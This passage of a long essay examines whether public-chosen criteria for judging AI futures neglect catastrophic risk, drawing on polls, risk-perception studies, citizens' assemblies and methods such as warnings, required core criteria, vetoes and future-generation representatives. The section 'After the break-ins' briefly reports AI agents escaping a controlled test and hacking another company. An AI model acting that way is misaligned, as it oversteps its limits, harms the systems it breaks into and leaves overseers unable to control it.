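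The public's principles and the company's overlapped by about half. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, such as for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. So the public's list differed considerably from the one company staff had written, even on a subject as specific as a chatbot's answers.

A speech published by PDIS, a digital innovation team in Taiwan's government, describes a related assembly with OpenAI. Participants used an online survey tool called All Our Ideas to prioritize competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. The 1,000 Americans surveyed also helped set the agenda for an online forum.

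These principles are criteria for judging an AI system, not a future. A chatbot could be honest, impartial and accessible in a future where AI has made most people richer, and also in one where AI has put millions out of work. Its good behaviour would count in favour of both futures, so it would not help Nadia choose between them. She would also need criteria for things that no single chatbot determines, such as who owns the most powerful systems and how people earn a living.

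### Free criteria for whole futures

None of these exercises asked people to write their own criteria and then use them to compare several complete AI futures. Participants in *Particip-AI* named harms and benefits freely, but for one application at a time. The Swiss assembly chose its own issues but had no scenarios to compare. The audience in Vaasa had four scenarios, all about democracy, and voted on which was most likely rather than which was best.

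*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a more open-ended workshop, in which participants were meant to imagine and negotiate alternative futures together. But the organisers had chosen the theme of "responsible openness", so people who cared most about something else still had to start there. Barnett and colleagues may have missed exercises that gave participants more choice, because they searched only one digital library of computing research and stopped at January 2025.

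Citizens' assemblies could do more to set the criteria for judging AI futures. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that they are exceptionally well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure. The Swiss and Snohomish assemblies spent most of their effort on policies, and it is hard to infer from a policy how much weight members gave to each value. The Swiss members wanted both a label for human-made work and a tax on AI providers that destroy jobs, but they did not say how much of one aim they would give up for the other.

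Snohomish residents came closest to stating an acceptable level of risk. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought the limit should be nearer 5%. They could argue about a figure because an auditor can count a system's mistakes. Nobody can measure the chance of a future catastrophe this way, so a limit on it would have to rely on somebody's estimate.

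## Whether self-chosen criteria neglect catastrophic risk

A group can debate the chance of a catastrophe only if someone has listed catastrophe as a criterion. People who want experts to set the criteria doubt that participants will do this. They argue that participants leave out disasters that have never happened because these don't easily come to mind. They also argue that participants who do list a vast harm give it too little weight, because billions of deaths don't feel much worse than thousands, and that the people with the most to lose, especially those not yet born, aren't there to object.

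The argument can succeed even if some of these steps fail. If Nadia lists catastrophe but gives it a weight of 0.05, well below the 0.16 at which her ranking would change, fast growth still ranks first, just as it would if she had forgotten catastrophe. But forgetting a harm and underweighting it are different problems, and the evidence for each is different.

### What comes to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they played people a list of names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and asked whether it contained more women or more men. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

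The same shortcut affects judgements of danger, but it doesn't always lead people to overlook rare ones. In a 1978 study of causes of death, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and homicide and underestimated deaths from diabetes and stroke. Tornadoes kill few people, but they make the news. By contrast, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite the argument that people neglect new kinds of risk and major catastrophes because these have few memorable precedents, though they did not test it.

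An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, but many films depict one. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that stories about superintelligence and human extinction may distract the public from more pressing issues, which assumes that some people do think about these dangers. News coverage can also bring the danger to mind. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten percentage points in a year of headlines about ChatGPT and warnings of extinction.

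People also don't dismiss extinction as absurd when a researcher brings it up. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to die out in the next 100 years, from any cause. The median answer was 5%, close to the 6% that 80 specialists gave for this century in another survey. But these figures depend heavily on the question. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. People who have to fill in a percentage may write 5 because it seems suitably small.

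### What people write and what they agree to

Polls come closest to asking for self-chosen criteria when they let people answer in their own words. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, in which the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high were asked to explain their main reason. The most common theme in their answers, at 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% wrote about false information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other malicious uses.

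The 17% who wrote about control make up about 10% of all adults, so perhaps two in a group of 20 participants would raise the subject. Some of them may have meant something milder than catastrophe, such as slow regulation. But Pew asked for only one main reason and did not ask people who rated the risks as medium. Someone who could list five criteria might well include control as the third or fourth.

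Two weeks later, YouGov (2025) asked Americans a closed question and found that 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, including 16% who were very concerned. Far more people therefore report this worry when asked about it directly than name it as their main reason for thinking AI is risky.

More recent closed questions produced even higher figures. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which about 80% considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with than YouGov's, because it asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while YouGov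 asked whether AI "will" end the human race. Both questions leave it unclear whether a concerned person thinks the disaster is likely or only thinks it would be terrible.

In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, people could agree with everything, and protecting workers was about as popular as human control, so we can't tell which they would choose if the two conflicted. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that came closer to testing priorities. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was possible but didn't rank AI as important, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI as important. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the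 6% among voters overall.

| Poll | What people did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Gave control of AI as their main reason for seeing high risks, in their own words | About 10% of adults |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Said they were concerned that AI would end the human race | 43% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Said AI was likely to cause extinction | 27% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Put AI among their top two issues | 6% |
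| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | Called human control of AI extremely or very important | About 80% |

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, but said he could do nothing to control what happened. An interviewer who asked him for criteria might write down "jobs" and treat the film as a passing remark. A single quote selected by reporters is weak evidence, but it shows how someone can think of a catastrophe without offering it as a criterion.

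### After the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI developers reported that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and that neither firm noticed at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). These incidents gave the public real examples of AI acting outside human control. If such examples make people think about risks, concern about catastrophe should have risen.

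The polls show at most a small change. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. After a summer of break-ins, 52% were still more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves.

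Neither of the questions that pollsters repeated was about catastrophe, though. The closest match is YouGov's question about the end of the human race, which concerned 46% of Americans in April 2023. That share fell to 37% by March 2025 and rose to 43% that June, a year before the break-ins. YouGov's more recent *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read about the break-ins, so politics probably explains part of the change.

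Other worries also grew. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. The incidents also coincided with calls from AI companies for slower development, so even a clear rise in concern would have several possible causes. Pew could repeat its open question to see whether more than 17% now write about control.

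### Thousands, millions and billions

Participants who think of a vast harm still have to decide how much weight to give it, and people respond little to the size of a harm. In an experiment in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

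People may think in proportions instead. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer rose from 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year to 100,000 when it killed 290,000. Someone who judges AI futures this way would give little weight to a disaster that killed a million people, about 0.01% of the world's population, but extinction should stand out because it would kill 100%.

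Slovic's work also provides the best evidence against the worry. In the late 1970s, he, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked groups of laypeople and a group of risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The laypeople expected nuclear power to kill very few people in an ordinary year but an enormous number in a disastrous one, so they had not simply overestimated the number of deaths. The experts' rankings followed average yearly deaths much more closely.

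Slovic concluded that laypeople have a broader idea of risk than experts, one that includes the potential for catastrophe, lack of control and the threat to future generations. An AI system that escapes human control would have all of these features. If his finding applies to AI, laypeople who score AI futures on safety may take the worst outcomes more seriously than experts who think in averages.

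However, researchers had chosen the hazard, so the finding shows how laypeople judge nuclear power when asked about it, not whether they would have raised it themselves. Nuclear power also had Hiroshima as a vivid precedent, and laypeople might not dread a less vivid danger in the same way.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of this question, thought the second difference was greater, because survivors can rebuild but extinction ends humanity's future.

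Other participants answered versions of the question that drew less attention to the victims or more attention to the future. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they chose the second difference.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
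| Catastrophes make 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Deaths, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Deaths, with a long and very happy future for humanity if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. They doubt that people's answers to the basic question reflect their considered views. In both countries, people who did better on a test of whether they could resist tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

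The shift is large for a reminder of only a few sentences. Part of it may be compliance, though, because participants could easily guess which answer the researchers had in mind. They were asked, in bold type, to "please remember" the long-term consequences, and then told that only extinction rules out recovery. The happy future is more than a reminder because it changes the facts, and people who expect a mediocre future can reasonably think that less is at stake.

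The answer to this question affects how people score futures. Suppose Nadia gives 100 to a future with no catastrophe and 0 to one in which everybody dies. If she thinks the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying is greater than the difference between 80% and everybody dying, she must give the future in which 80% die less than 50. If she thinks the second difference is greater, she must give it more than 50. A reminder would move about a quarter of the British participants from one side of 50 to the other, even though the futures would be the same.

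The period a scenario covers could matter for the same reason. The British government's scenarios describe AI up to 2030, so participants have little sense of what would be lost afterwards. Describing the following century might have the same effect as the reminder, but the organisers would have to invent the description, and a cheerful version would sway participants much more than a neutral one.

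### Important, but not first

People can think extinction is very bad without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of the Americans they surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 Americans in a separate study ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

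People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which that average does not show. Their ranks varied more than if everybody had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Participants probably didn't calculate the expected deaths, since a 30% chance of killing 8 billion people means 2.4 billion deaths on average, far more than poor healthcare could cause.

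The researchers tried to change this in two experiments. In one, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This comparison cut the median chance they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no clear effect on how they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare (0.64 against 0.54, on a scale from −3 to +3). In the other experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences. Their priorities did not change either (−0.69 against −0.68), though their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

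Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. But the untrained groups in the two experiments, which used the same scale, averaged +0.54 and −0.68. That gap is far larger than the effect of either intervention. The people in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth, which may have raised the priority they gave it. Something else may explain the gap, because the researchers did not assign people at random between the two experiments. Still, the gap is reason to doubt that the priorities are fixed.

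Some polls that require a choice also show people putting safety first. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said that developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more than keeping a national lead, and 23% said the opposite. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. "Safety" can mean protection from fraud as well as from extinction, and people would give up a national lead more readily than healthcare. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people won't give up anything for safety.

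### Whether catastrophe crowds out everyday harms

If an organiser does bring up catastrophe, critics of such warnings fear that people will pay less attention to bias, false information and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

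The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, though they rated their potential impact about equally.

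This is good news for organisers who want to mention catastrophe, but it applies to ratings, and people can raise one rating without lowering another. Nadia, however, is dividing up a fixed total, so any weight she gives to catastrophe has to come from her other criteria, even if she cares about jobs as much as before. The experiments also measured answers just after participants saw a few headlines, and months of frightening coverage could have a different effect.

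### What experts leave out

Experts don't reliably include catastrophe among their criteria either, despite their reputation for doing so. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public debate, discusses influential commentators who wanted to set the subject aside. Among them were the editors of *Nature*, who urged readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If those editors had drawn up a list of criteria that year, they might have left out extinction. The omission would have been deliberate, so a reminder would not have changed it.

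An expert list can also lack a separate criterion for catastrophe, even when the experts who wrote it take the risk seriously. The Government Office for Science warns in its key findings that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments do nothing. But none of its six uncertainties is about catastrophe alone, so someone who used them as criteria could not weight extinction separately. The Centre for Future Generations covered disasters but little of everyday life, so it would have missed the worry that Americans most often gave Pew in their own words, that AI will make people less capable and less connected.

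An expert list therefore guarantees attention to catastrophe only if the organisers choose experts who care about it. When Schubert and colleagues put their basic question to people recruited largely through groups devoted to reducing existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public. A panel drawn from those groups would surely list extinction and give it more weight than most of the public would.

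### Who is not in the room

Nobody can interview the people who would live after 2100, so they have no vote when Nadia's group averages its weights. Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that there could be 10 quadrillion future human lives. If all of those people had a vote, everyone alive today would together have less than a millionth of the total.

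How serious this gap is depends on the catastrophe. If a disaster leaves survivors, a process that neglects their descendants ignores people who will exist and suffer from it. Extinction is harder to judge, because the missing generations would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether this would harm them. The public seems unsure too. In a survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, the average answer to whether a happy person's coming into existence makes the world better was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

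People alive today can still care about later generations. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons for thinking extinction bad, they most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two concern more than the immediate victims. But these participants were responding to a list, and when Schubert and colleagues didn't remind people of the long-term consequences, most answered as if the immediate deaths mattered most. An organiser could appoint somebody to speak for future people, though this would change who is represented as well as what is said.

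Many living people are absent too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for stressing existential risk while overlooking people whom AI already harms, especially in poorer countries. Adding a spokesperson for people living in 2200 to an exercise in London or Washington, but none for Kenyans alive today, would make this neglect worse even as it gave future people a voice.

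Other harms would fall on victims who can't take part in choosing the criteria. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked Americans how much 16 possible problems with AI worried them. The suffering of AI systems came last, well below the other 15. The survey listed this item, so forgetting can't explain the result. Clearer Thinking suggests that many people find AI consciousness implausible or don't think AI deserves moral consideration. Animals are in a similar position. None of the main reasons that Pew reports concerns them, and the bird experiment suggests that people who do think of animals may not distinguish a small harm from a very large one.

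A slow loss of human control is different because people often notice it beginning. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 50% of respondents were very concerned that AI would make people more dependent on technology, three times as many as were very concerned about extinction. The Government Office for Science also lists human dependence on AI as a possible source of serious harm. But a participant who writes "people keep thinking for themselves" may have schoolchildren in mind, and when she scores Take-Off, she may not ask whether a government could still override the machines that run its power grid.

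### Mistake or considered value

Suppose an organiser reminds Nadia about catastrophe and she gives it a weight of only 0.05. The organiser may think she has made a mistake, and Nadia may reply that the weight reflects her values. Either could be right, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which.

Her reasons would help us interpret the weight she chose. If she says a catastrophe is very unlikely, she has put a belief about probability into her weight, when it belongs in her scores. If she says nobody can prevent one, that matters for choosing a policy but not for judging how good a future would be. If she had imagined a disaster from which people soon recover, she has misunderstood the criterion. But she may say that she understands all this and cares more about people who are ill or poor today than about people who might exist in a thousand years. That is a moral position many thoughtful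 people share. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine such preferences, which could partly explain why their participants ranked extinction so low.

People gave very different answers after Schubert and colleagues reminded them of the future, as one would expect if they had overlooked it. Coleman and colleagues made the stakes clearer and taught people to multiply, but the participants' priorities did not change, as one would expect of a settled value. These results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the questions were different. A person can come to see extinction as uniquely bad and still want the next pound to go to hospitals. Stability alone doesn't prove that people have thought about the matter, because a habit can be as hard to change as a value.

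An organiser could separate the two more directly with a few checks:

- Ask for weights on disasters that kill a million people, a billion people and everyone. If the weights are the same, ask why. Nadia may have a reason, or she may be surprised.
- Give half the participants a reminder about future generations and the other half an equally vivid one about people in need today. If each group follows whichever reminder it read, neither set of weights is a settled value.
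- Let participants hear the strongest case against their own weight and then explain it to somebody who disagrees.
- Ask again a month later, without the reminder.

People who give catastrophe a high weight should go through the same checks, since Owen's 0.3 could come from careful thought about irreversible harm or from a film he saw the night before. An organiser also cannot treat the arithmetic of expected deaths as a neutral standard for finding errors in people's weights. Some people reject it because they think preventing catastrophe should come before everything else, and others because they put duties to living people first. If Nadia knows what the arithmetic implies and still chooses 0.05 a month later, the organiser can disagree with her but has no good grounds for calling her weight a mistake.

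## Ways to combine free choice with guaranteed coverage

Nadia has to think of catastrophe before she can decide what weight to give it, however small. Organisers can account for criteria that participants forget in several ways. The least restrictive is to ask people to think again, and the most restrictive is to remove a future from the ranking whatever participants think of it.

### Asking people to try again

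The easiest remedy is to tell people that their list is probably incomplete. In 2010 Bond and colleagues tested this on the 295 MBA students listing their objectives for an internship. The students wrote 6.4 objectives on average, and each then received one of six instructions at random. One group read only a request to review the list and add anything missing. The other five first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more.

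| Instruction | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The plain request had very little effect. The warning produced five times as many additions, although it did not name any objectives. Higher targets also helped, though students who had to find nine objectives stopped at about five on average. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their first list.

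Category headings added little to the warning, and the difference between 3.56 and 2.77 could be due to chance. In the experiment with 158 new MBA students, those who had headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs" from the start listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those with blank lines, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives on the master list. The headings made the entries more specific without covering more of the master list, so an organiser can't rely on a list's length to judge its coverage.

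Sample objectives seem to have done harm. A third group of these students saw four examples at the top of the page. Not counting the help the examples gave them, they wrote about as many objectives as the group with blank lines, but they missed an average of 10.8 objectives on the master list. Memory researchers have found that showing people part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The choice of examples may have made this worse, because three of the four were about the reputation or ranking of the school or its faculty. An organiser who used growth, innovation and competitiveness as examples of criteria could narrow people's thinking about AI in the same way.

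The internship students rated their additions as highly as their first entries, but they had just read a warning that missing objectives are equally important, so some may have been repeating it. The ratings from doctoral students who chose a dissertation topic are better evidence, because those students were given category headings and no warning. A week later, they rated their additions 7.3 out of 9, compared with 7.7 for their first entries.

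For AI futures, the headings could be "my own life", "my country", "people elsewhere" and "people born later". The last might lead someone to think of catastrophe without the organiser naming it, though Bond and colleagues tested only personal decisions. A warning that names no criteria leaves participants almost entirely free to choose their own. The main risk is that they pad their lists. Someone who has to add six criteria may write six versions of "safety", which would probably give safety more weight than she intended.

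### Writing first and seeing the list second

A master list is a long set of examples, so seeing it first could narrow people's thinking. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to consult one only after they have thought for themselves. This order also records which criteria people came up with on their own, which nobody can recover if they see the list first. If Nadia writes her own criteria in blue and adds others from the master list in red, an analyst can later calculate her ranking from the blue ones alone.

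The list is still worth showing, because even after the most successful prompts, students recognised many more objectives on it. To make the list less dependent on experts, organisers can build it from criteria that members of the public wrote in a pilot. The pilot would probably need more than the five to nine people who were enough for the Swiss wastewater decisions, because AI futures cover much more. Experts could then add dangers that nobody had named and label them as expert additions.

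Bond and colleagues recommend the same order for groups. Members write alone, try to double their lists, and only then take turns reading out one objective at a time. The group removes only duplicates, so it keeps a concern that only one person raised, which a panel negotiating a short list might drop. But the combined list can become too long to score. Bond and colleagues imagine a decision with 30 objectives, of which 8 help to screen out poor options and 5 go into the formal comparison. Somebody has to choose those 5, and could easily leave out avoiding a rare disaster.

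### A required core

To prevent this, an organiser can require everybody to score a few core criteria, including catastrophe, as well as the ones they chose. Bond and colleagues did not test this, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. Everybody scores catastrophe, but participants still decide how much each score counts. If Nadia gives catastrophe a weight of zero, her ranking is the same as it would have been without that criterion.

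The organiser should ask for a reason when someone chooses a weight of zero. The same should apply to weights close to zero, so that nobody enters a small number just to avoid the question. The answer helps show whether the weight reflects a considered value or a misplaced belief about probability. Someone may also answer that they have already counted the danger under safety, which is a good reason because it avoids counting it twice.

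The number of core criteria matters because people tend to spread their weight evenly. Someone who did this with five criteria of her own would give catastrophe a weight of 0.17 if it were the only core criterion, but 0.125 if it were one of three. In Nadia's example, the winner changed at about 0.16, so adding two criteria to the core could change the winner. Organisers can reduce this effect by asking participants to compare catastrophe directly with the criterion they care about most.

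The core is a small fixed list of criteria. Each one should either be something people often leave out but endorse when they see it, or concern people who cannot take part. Life in poorer countries meets the second condition if the exercise takes place in London. Jobs probably don't need a place, since participants tend to raise them anyway. The values of whoever writes the list will influence it, so the organisers should publish their reason for including each item.

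### Vetoes and who sets them

A veto threshold guarantees more than a required core because it rules out dangerous futures, but it can also leave participants with much less freedom to choose.

If the organisers set the limit, they decide part of the result in advance. With a 2% limit on the chance of catastrophe, which only slow progress meets, Nadia's weights would not affect the result. If the participants set a common limit, they need a rule for disagreements. One very cautious person can exclude every future for the whole group if a single veto is enough, but if a majority has to agree, the others can override someone who considers a risk absolutely unacceptable. Both problems disappear if each person's veto applies only to their own ranking, as principles do in Multicriteria Mapping.

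Even a personal veto gives power back to experts. Nadia can decide that she won't accept more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, but she can't work out by herself how dangerous steady adoption would be. If one specialist tells her 3% and another tells her 7%, whether she rules out that future depends on whom she believes, and the organisers chose the specialists. The same disagreement matters less if she uses a weight instead of a veto. It would change the future's total by 8 points with a weight of 0.2 on the scale from a 10% chance to none.

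Organisers can limit this power by asking participants for their maximum before they hear any estimates. The organisers can then publish each ranking with and without the veto, using both the lowest and the highest estimate.

### Someone to speak for the future

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed Future Design, an approach in which some participants act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate on its behalf. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with 180 students in Japan. Each "generation" of three students had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen to share. If they took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next generation. In some chains of generations, one student in each generation had instructions to negotiate for later generations but still received a share of the current generation's money.

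Of the groups with such a representative, 60% (21 of 35) chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28% (7 of 25) of the groups without one. The representatives' fellow group members also argued for that sum more often than students in the other groups did. The role helped most in groups where few members were generous to begin with.

The 60 groups provide weaker evidence than 60 independent groups would, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and there were only 12 chains. It was also obvious in the game that later groups would want more money. But people born in 2100 might want both the medicines that fast AI progress could bring and protection from its dangers, so a representative has to guess how they would weigh one against the other.

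People can also take the perspective of future generations without a group. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) used a one-person version of the game. Participants first imagined themselves in the next generation and wrote a request to the present one, then made their choice as members of the present generation. According to a later review of this research, this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

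That review appears in *The impact of imaginary future generations* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a survey experiment with 950 people in Taiwan. Half of them imagined taking a time machine to 2050 and wrote down what they found. They then "returned" as representatives of future generations and chose between climate policies. They were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer a carbon tax to no carbon tax. However, the exercise asked them about scenery, air quality and changes in the environment, while the comparison group did no writing, so some of the effect may have come from thinking about pollution rather than about future people.

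The approach does not always work. Kuo and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which it influenced rural residents but had little effect on city dwellers, and another in which it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. They also suggest that it works partly through social pressure, which reduces participants' freedom. Someone sitting beside the spokesperson for the unborn may give catastrophe more weight to avoid looking selfish. Letting participants set their weights in private would reduce that pressure.

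### Questioning specialists before scoring

Participants may also overlook a danger because they have never heard of it, and thinking harder won't help. They can question specialists before they settle their scores, as citizens do in Deliberative Mapping. If they add criteria afterwards, the organisers should record these separately as coming from the discussion.

The participants' own lists can set the agenda. If Nadia has written "health", she can ask a specialist whether AI is likely to cure diseases in the slow future too. This leaves her freer than a lecture on the risks the specialist considers important would. The organisers should invite specialists who disagree about the danger and have them explain what evidence would change their minds. Attendance can be a problem, though, as it was in the Norfolk project on geoengineering.

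### Language models as prompters and stand-ins

Organisers can also use language models to suggest criteria. But the lists that GPT-4o Mini wrote for Simon and Siebert were repetitive and incomplete. All but one had around 20 objectives, and many of these were means to an end, even when the prompt told the model to leave means out. For two of the six decisions, the researchers added advice on how to find objectives and an expert critique of the model's first attempt to the prompt. The lists shrank to six objectives, and their scores for avoiding repetition rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Their completeness scores hardly changed, rising from 3 to 4 for one decision and falling from 5 to 4.5 for the other.

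*CritLens* (2026), which presents a tool for finding criteria in reviews, reports similar weaknesses. In its case studies, the initial criteria had a coverage rate below 60%. When a model compared criteria in pairs, only 57.3% of the resulting tables were consistent. In an inconsistent table, health might rank above jobs, jobs above income, and income above health. Given this inconsistency, organisers shouldn't rely on a model to set weights either.

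Even a complete list of criteria from a model would not show what Nadia cares about, and the company that built the model may have a stake in how people judge AI futures. Simon and Siebert recommend that people list their own criteria before seeing the model's, so that its suggestions don't anchor them, and then merge the two lists themselves.

A printed list of suggestions may be safer than a conversation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people who talked to a model leaned more towards personal concerns, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, than people who read a fixed text of considerations produced by the same models. This happened even though the researchers had told the models not to recommend an action or promote any values. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, so a break before participants weight their criteria might help. The text may also have influenced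 its readers, but the experiment can't show this because everyone received AI material at that stage.

Some researchers want models to stand in for the participants. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe software in which AI agents with different backgrounds and values debate a policy, and users choose the indicators for judging the outcome. The software can replay past policy debates to test whether it reproduces their outcomes, but the researchers report no results from these tests, so *KITA AI* is still a proposal. They also warn that its output should not count as consulting the population. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes a simulated panel that negotiates the criteria and selects the scenarios. This would be quick and easy to repeat, but human participants would choose neither the criteria nor the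 scenarios.

A realistic debate does not guarantee accurate results. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions of whom AI policies would help or harm with experts' assessments. A single prompt covering all the stakeholders scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than a separate agent for each, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Letting the agents revise their answers together changed the score by at most 0.02. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and predicting who benefits from a policy is different from knowing what people value.

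Stand-ins may do better when they begin with a real person's views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviewed each of 746 people and then represented them in a discussion about how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two alternatives. However, people who joined the discussion talked to four AI agents, so the experiment does not show how being represented by an agent compares with joining a discussion among people.

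Agents could also give some participants more influence than others. In almost 6,000 discussions with simulated people, those who told their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less got results closer to what they wanted. In an earlier trial, agents drafted general policy statements and always agreed at the first opportunity, so Anthis and colleagues introduced the budget to force trade-offs. Lists of criteria may have the same problem, since hardly anyone will object to "avoiding catastrophe" until they have to take weight from another criterion.

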